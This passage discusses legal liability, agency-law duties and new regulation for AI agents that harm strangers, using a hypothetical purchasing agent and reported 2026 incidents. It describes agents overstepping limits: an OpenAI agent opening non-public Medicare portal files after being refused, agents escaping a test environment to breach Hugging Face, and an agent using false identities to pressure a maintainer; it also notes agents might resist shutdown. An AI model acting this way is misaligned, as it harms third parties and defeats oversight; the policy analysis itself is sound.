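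Whoever runs the arrangement can also abuse it. A bank, a TrustRoot or an escrow administrator can exclude a seller, and a dominant marketplace can raise its fees because sellers have nowhere else to go. The medieval law merchant could likewise demand bribes. The threat of losing customers restrains an intermediary only if buyers and sellers can move to another one and take their records with them.

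None of these arrangements covers much more than the purchase price. Suppose the forty pumps do arrive, the evaluator counts them and the wholesaler gets its money. A month later, a faulty pump floods a café and causes 20,000 dollars of damage. The escrow account is empty, and a refund for one pump is 25 dollars. The café owner wasn't a party to the sale, so they never agreed to arbitration and have no payment to dispute. The same is true of a company whose website an agent breaks into, and of the gym member who lost a place in a class.

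## Courts, regulators and liability when an agent harms a stranger

If an agent breaks into a website, the owner can't insist on escrow, because there was no sale. A court can still order whoever is responsible to pay, even without a prior agreement.

Suppose the repair firm rents its purchasing agent from a service provider, which built it on another company's model. While looking for cheap pumps, the agent gets into a rival wholesaler's private price files and takes the wholesaler's online shop offline for a day. The wholesaler loses 20,000 dollars and could try to recover it from the repair firm (the principal), the service provider (the operator) or the developer of the model.

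### Who can be made to pay

Contract law helps only people who made a deal. If the original forty pumps never arrive, the repair firm can sue the seller for breach of contract, even if no person read the order. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two programs form a contract without human review. The seller might object that its agent had no permission to sell at 25 dollars a pump. But under the rule of *apparent authority*, the seller is usually bound if its own conduct gave the buyer good reason to think the agent had permission. The buyer will find that harder to show if the price was suspiciously low.

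The rival wholesaler has no contract with anyone involved, so it would probably have to prove *negligence*, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care and this caused the loss. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the provider could have restricted which systems its agents enter for 3,000 dollars a year, cutting the yearly chance of a 20,000-dollar loss from 30% to 5%. The restriction would have prevented an average of 5,000 dollars of harm a year, more than it cost, so leaving it out was careless. If the provider had adopted it and the accident happened anyway, the rival would bear the loss.

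Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Employers are strictly liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work, but it isn't settled whether courts will treat an AI agent like an employee. Strict liability also applies to makers of defective products. A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 counts software, including AI, as a product. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the rival wholesaler couldn't.

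| Defendant | Likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repair firm | Careless instructions, or strict liability as if for an employee | It may have had no warning, and little money |
| Service provider | Careless limits or monitoring | Most of the evidence is in its own logs |
| Developer | Careless design, or a defective product | The instructions or tools may have caused the act, not the model |

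Blaming the agent is unlikely to work as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a passenger relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The victim also cannot sue the agent, which owns nothing, unless a legislature creates something like the A-corp.

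### What agency law offers

The law has rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, trustees and company directors. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines these rules with economists' work on the same relationship and asks how much of each applies to AI. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the American rules, an AI agent isn't legally an agent, because the role is reserved for individuals, organisations and others that can have legal rights and duties. Kolt therefore uses agency law mainly as a source of principles for designing and regulating AI agents.

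He identifies four problems that human and AI agents share. The agent may know things the principal doesn't, its authority may be unclear, it may serve somebody else's interests, and it may pass work to others. The law gives human agents a duty for each:

- A human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal about facts that matter to the job.
- The agent must stay within its authority, read unclear instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask.
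- It must be loyal, so it may not take a private profit from the deal, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information.
- It may normally appoint a helper only if it reasonably believes the principal agrees, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal.

These duties are a useful specification for a purchasing agent. A reasonable human buyer told to "get us some decent pumps" would understand, without being told, to stay out of other companies' files. The duty of loyalty would also prevent a service provider from steering the repair firm towards sellers that pay it a commission, at least without telling the firm. Kolt points out that users may not know about such conflicts. He would require agents to disclose them, and suggests that an agent might also have to justify how its actions serve the user.

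These duties are hard to turn into software. The duty to disclose depends on what the agent knows, and researchers have no reliable way to find that out. Kolt mentions a partial solution from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would judge AI agents by objective standards instead of looking for intentions. A court could then ask whether a reasonable buyer would have entered the rival's system, without deciding what the purchasing agent believed.

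Agency law was also built mostly to protect principals. A perfectly loyal agent might break into the rival's files to help the repair firm. Kolt argues that designing agents to serve a single user is too narrow a goal because it ignores harm to everyone else.

### Why its usual tools fit AI agents badly

Principals traditionally control human agents in three ways, and Kolt finds problems with each.

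People who hire human agents use incentives, such as commissions and bonuses. An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. A developer could train it to care, but then it might put its own finances ahead of its user's, which is the conflict of interest that agency law is supposed to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which a bonus won't fix.

Principals also monitor their agents, which costs more when an agent works fast and at large scale. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may have similar faults, and people might rely on them too much. Monitoring also only finds misconduct, so somebody still has to act on it.

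The remaining option is sanctions. A principal can dismiss a human agent, and a court can fine or imprison them. Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious equivalent for software. A principal can shut down an AI agent, but this may be expensive if important work depends on it, and Kolt takes seriously the possibility that some agents will resist.

Kolt's argument applies most strongly to sanctions aimed at the software, although the agents in the simulated market did respond to fines. He also cites the counterargument that AI companies may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. A sanction on the company can therefore change an agent's behaviour even if the sanction has no direct effect on the agent.

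The division between disloyal and incompetent agents also leaves out agents like the one that caused an international incident in 2026 by doing its assigned research too persistently.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files after the site refused it access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

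Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips |
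| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions in parliament |

OpenAI detected the hack and identified the agent responsible. The portal's own defences had failed to detect it, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. It seems unlikely that the agency would have identified the culprit alone, since it didn't know the hack had happened. Ministers also feared at first that the agent had breached three other public bodies, but later concluded that its visits to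 their sites were normal.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* calculates that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. It told the government it had spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

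This should have been an easy case legally. OpenAI had developed the model, was running the agent and had given it the task, so nobody could shift the blame to another company. It was also rich, and it admitted what had happened. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but the police have not opened an investigation. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

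Intent is probably one obstacle. Under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI maintains that the breach was unintentional and that it learned of it only in August. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought early on that OpenAI had probably not broken the law.

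Any compensation would also have been small. The government considered the direct harm minor, and Arab48 reports that the information the agent obtained later became public. OpenAI apologised and offered technical help. The responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, which is a sensible repair, but the victim has to carry it out.

### Hugging Face and an open-source maintainer

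OpenAI might not have found the Medicare breach without an earlier victim, the AI platform Hugging Face. In July, agents OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, then began the wider review of its agents' past activity that uncovered the Medicare breach. By September it had revealed six more instances of misbehaviour, as ITPro reports.

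Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later counted about 700 agents in the attack. It would be hard to decide which of them to punish, but for a claim against OpenAI, it is enough that they all belonged to the company.

OpenAI has faced no known legal penalty. It paused part of its training for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, but neither step compensates Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still sue for the cost of its repairs, and OpenAI's published technical report on what its agents did would give it an advantage that few victims have.

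In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source program to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainer could judge the code without knowing who had sent it, and that was enough to prevent the harm. It is harder for a recipient to recognise that seemingly different people are a single agent, which is the Sybil problem again. The institute could connect them more easily because it was running the test. The code never went in, so a court had no damage to compensate. A maintainer who had accepted it might have discovered the damage months later and had only invented names to sue.

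### Rules that reach the developer

The Medicare case exposed a gap in the reporting rules. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report a breach by their agents, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so (Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

The Australian government announced its response on 10 November. Companies that want to run advanced AI in the country would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent assessments and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could fine companies that don't comply, although the government hasn't set the amounts. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

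The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone at the company wanted the model to break in. The offence resembles negligence, but it carries a criminal penalty and doesn't require a victim to sue. So far it is only one option in a review whose recommendations the government has accepted.

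The European Union's AI Act already regulates the companies behind the largest models. It lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes to them and restrict their sale. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

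This probably would not have covered something like the Medicare breach, even in Europe. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Opening a list of file names probably doesn't qualify. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Any fine would go to public funds, not to the victim.

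An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include advertising agents as safely contained while knowing otherwise. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates the order.

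Two bills that California legislators introduced in 2025 rely on outside checks. AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors. SB 813, in its original form, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give developers of certified models some protection against injury claims. This protection might persuade developers to accept stricter checks. It would also weaken the cases of some people harmed by certified models, so the public would need considerable confidence in the certifiers.

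### A promise to the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord works mostly through relationships, although it is in writing and mentions auditors. The companies want government contracts, favourable rules and the president's goodwill for years to come, so they have something to lose if they break their word, which means a high δ in the repeated game.

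But the government decides what counts as cheating and whether to retaliate. It may overlook a violation by a company it needs, or change its mind after an election. The owner of a breached website isn't a party to the relationship. The owner can complain to the White House, but nobody there has to read the complaint, whereas a court must answer a properly brought claim. The accord might prevent some incidents through better controls, but it offers nothing to people harmed by the incidents it doesn't prevent.

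### When the victim depends on a confession

A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to notify the government within three days of discovering the breach, the notice would have come 27 days earlier, but it would still have taken 54 days to discover the breach.

A law that punishes companies for what they report might discourage them from looking for problems. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, which nobody had required it to do. A company that expects to be punished for what it finds could keep fewer logs. The duty to report should therefore come with a duty to keep records and search them.

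Companies must also have a reason to report what they find. Suppose that admitting a breach costs a developer 10 million dollars in lost business. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody does find out, it loses the 10 million anyway and pays a fine of F million. With a probability q of discovery, silence costs q(10 + F) million on average, so reporting is cheaper when

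F > 10(1 − q)/q.

The fine must exceed 10 million dollars if outsiders would discover half of all breaches, and 90 million if they would discover one in ten. Independent inspections and protection for whistleblowers raise this share, which makes moderate fines more effective. The Australian plan includes independent assessments, but the head of the Australian Computer Society has asked where the qualified people will come from.

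Governments and firms also have to be able to receive a report. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, and the agency took another four days to confirm the weakness, which would have been a long delay during an attack.

### Borders and empty accounts

Suing a foreign defendant is more expensive and less certain. If the repair firm must pay a lawyer abroad $1,500 to recover $1,000, it won't sue even if it is sure to win, unless the loser must pay the winner's legal costs. A government has more leverage because it can make compliance a condition of doing business in the country. That works on companies that want the country's customers, but an anonymous operator in another jurisdiction may not care.

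Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the operator has little money. Suppose an operator has 5,000 dollars and its agent has a 10% chance of causing 100,000 dollars of damage. A safeguard costing 2,000 dollars would remove the risk, preventing 10,000 dollars of damage on average. But the operator can lose only the 5,000 dollars it has, so its average loss without the safeguard is 500 dollars, and it has no financial reason to buy one. Raising the damages to a million dollars would not change that incentive. A legislature could require insurance, or let victims claim from the developer as well.

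### How far a few large developers can answer for the rest

Supporters of liability can reply that these problems are smaller for AI than for most new technologies. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they are easy to find and can afford to pay damages. A rule for the developers of the three main model families would affect a large share of agents. Developers can also correct a fault in every copy of a model, which no operator can do.

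The incidents partly support this. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack within four days of its disclosure, paused some of its training and searched its records for other cases. The company had a reputation, customers and relations with governments to protect. Outsiders don't have to catch every incident at a company like that, because a single scandal can lead it to look for other incidents itself.

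But OpenAI was also identifiable and solvent in the Medicare case, and the result was still only an apology. Nobody outside OpenAI detected the break-in promptly, and no rule clearly covered unintended break-ins. Australia's plans would address both problems if parliament passes them and the regulator can hire people able to do the work.

The reply is weaker for agents that a developer neither runs nor monitors. Once someone downloads an openly available model, its developer may have no logs to search and no way to switch the agent off. A developer also shouldn't have to pay for every crime committed with its product. If the wholesaler uses a sound model to advertise pumps it never intends to ship, the wholesaler is at fault. The repair firm still has to find the wholesaler while the wholesaler has money left to pay compensation.
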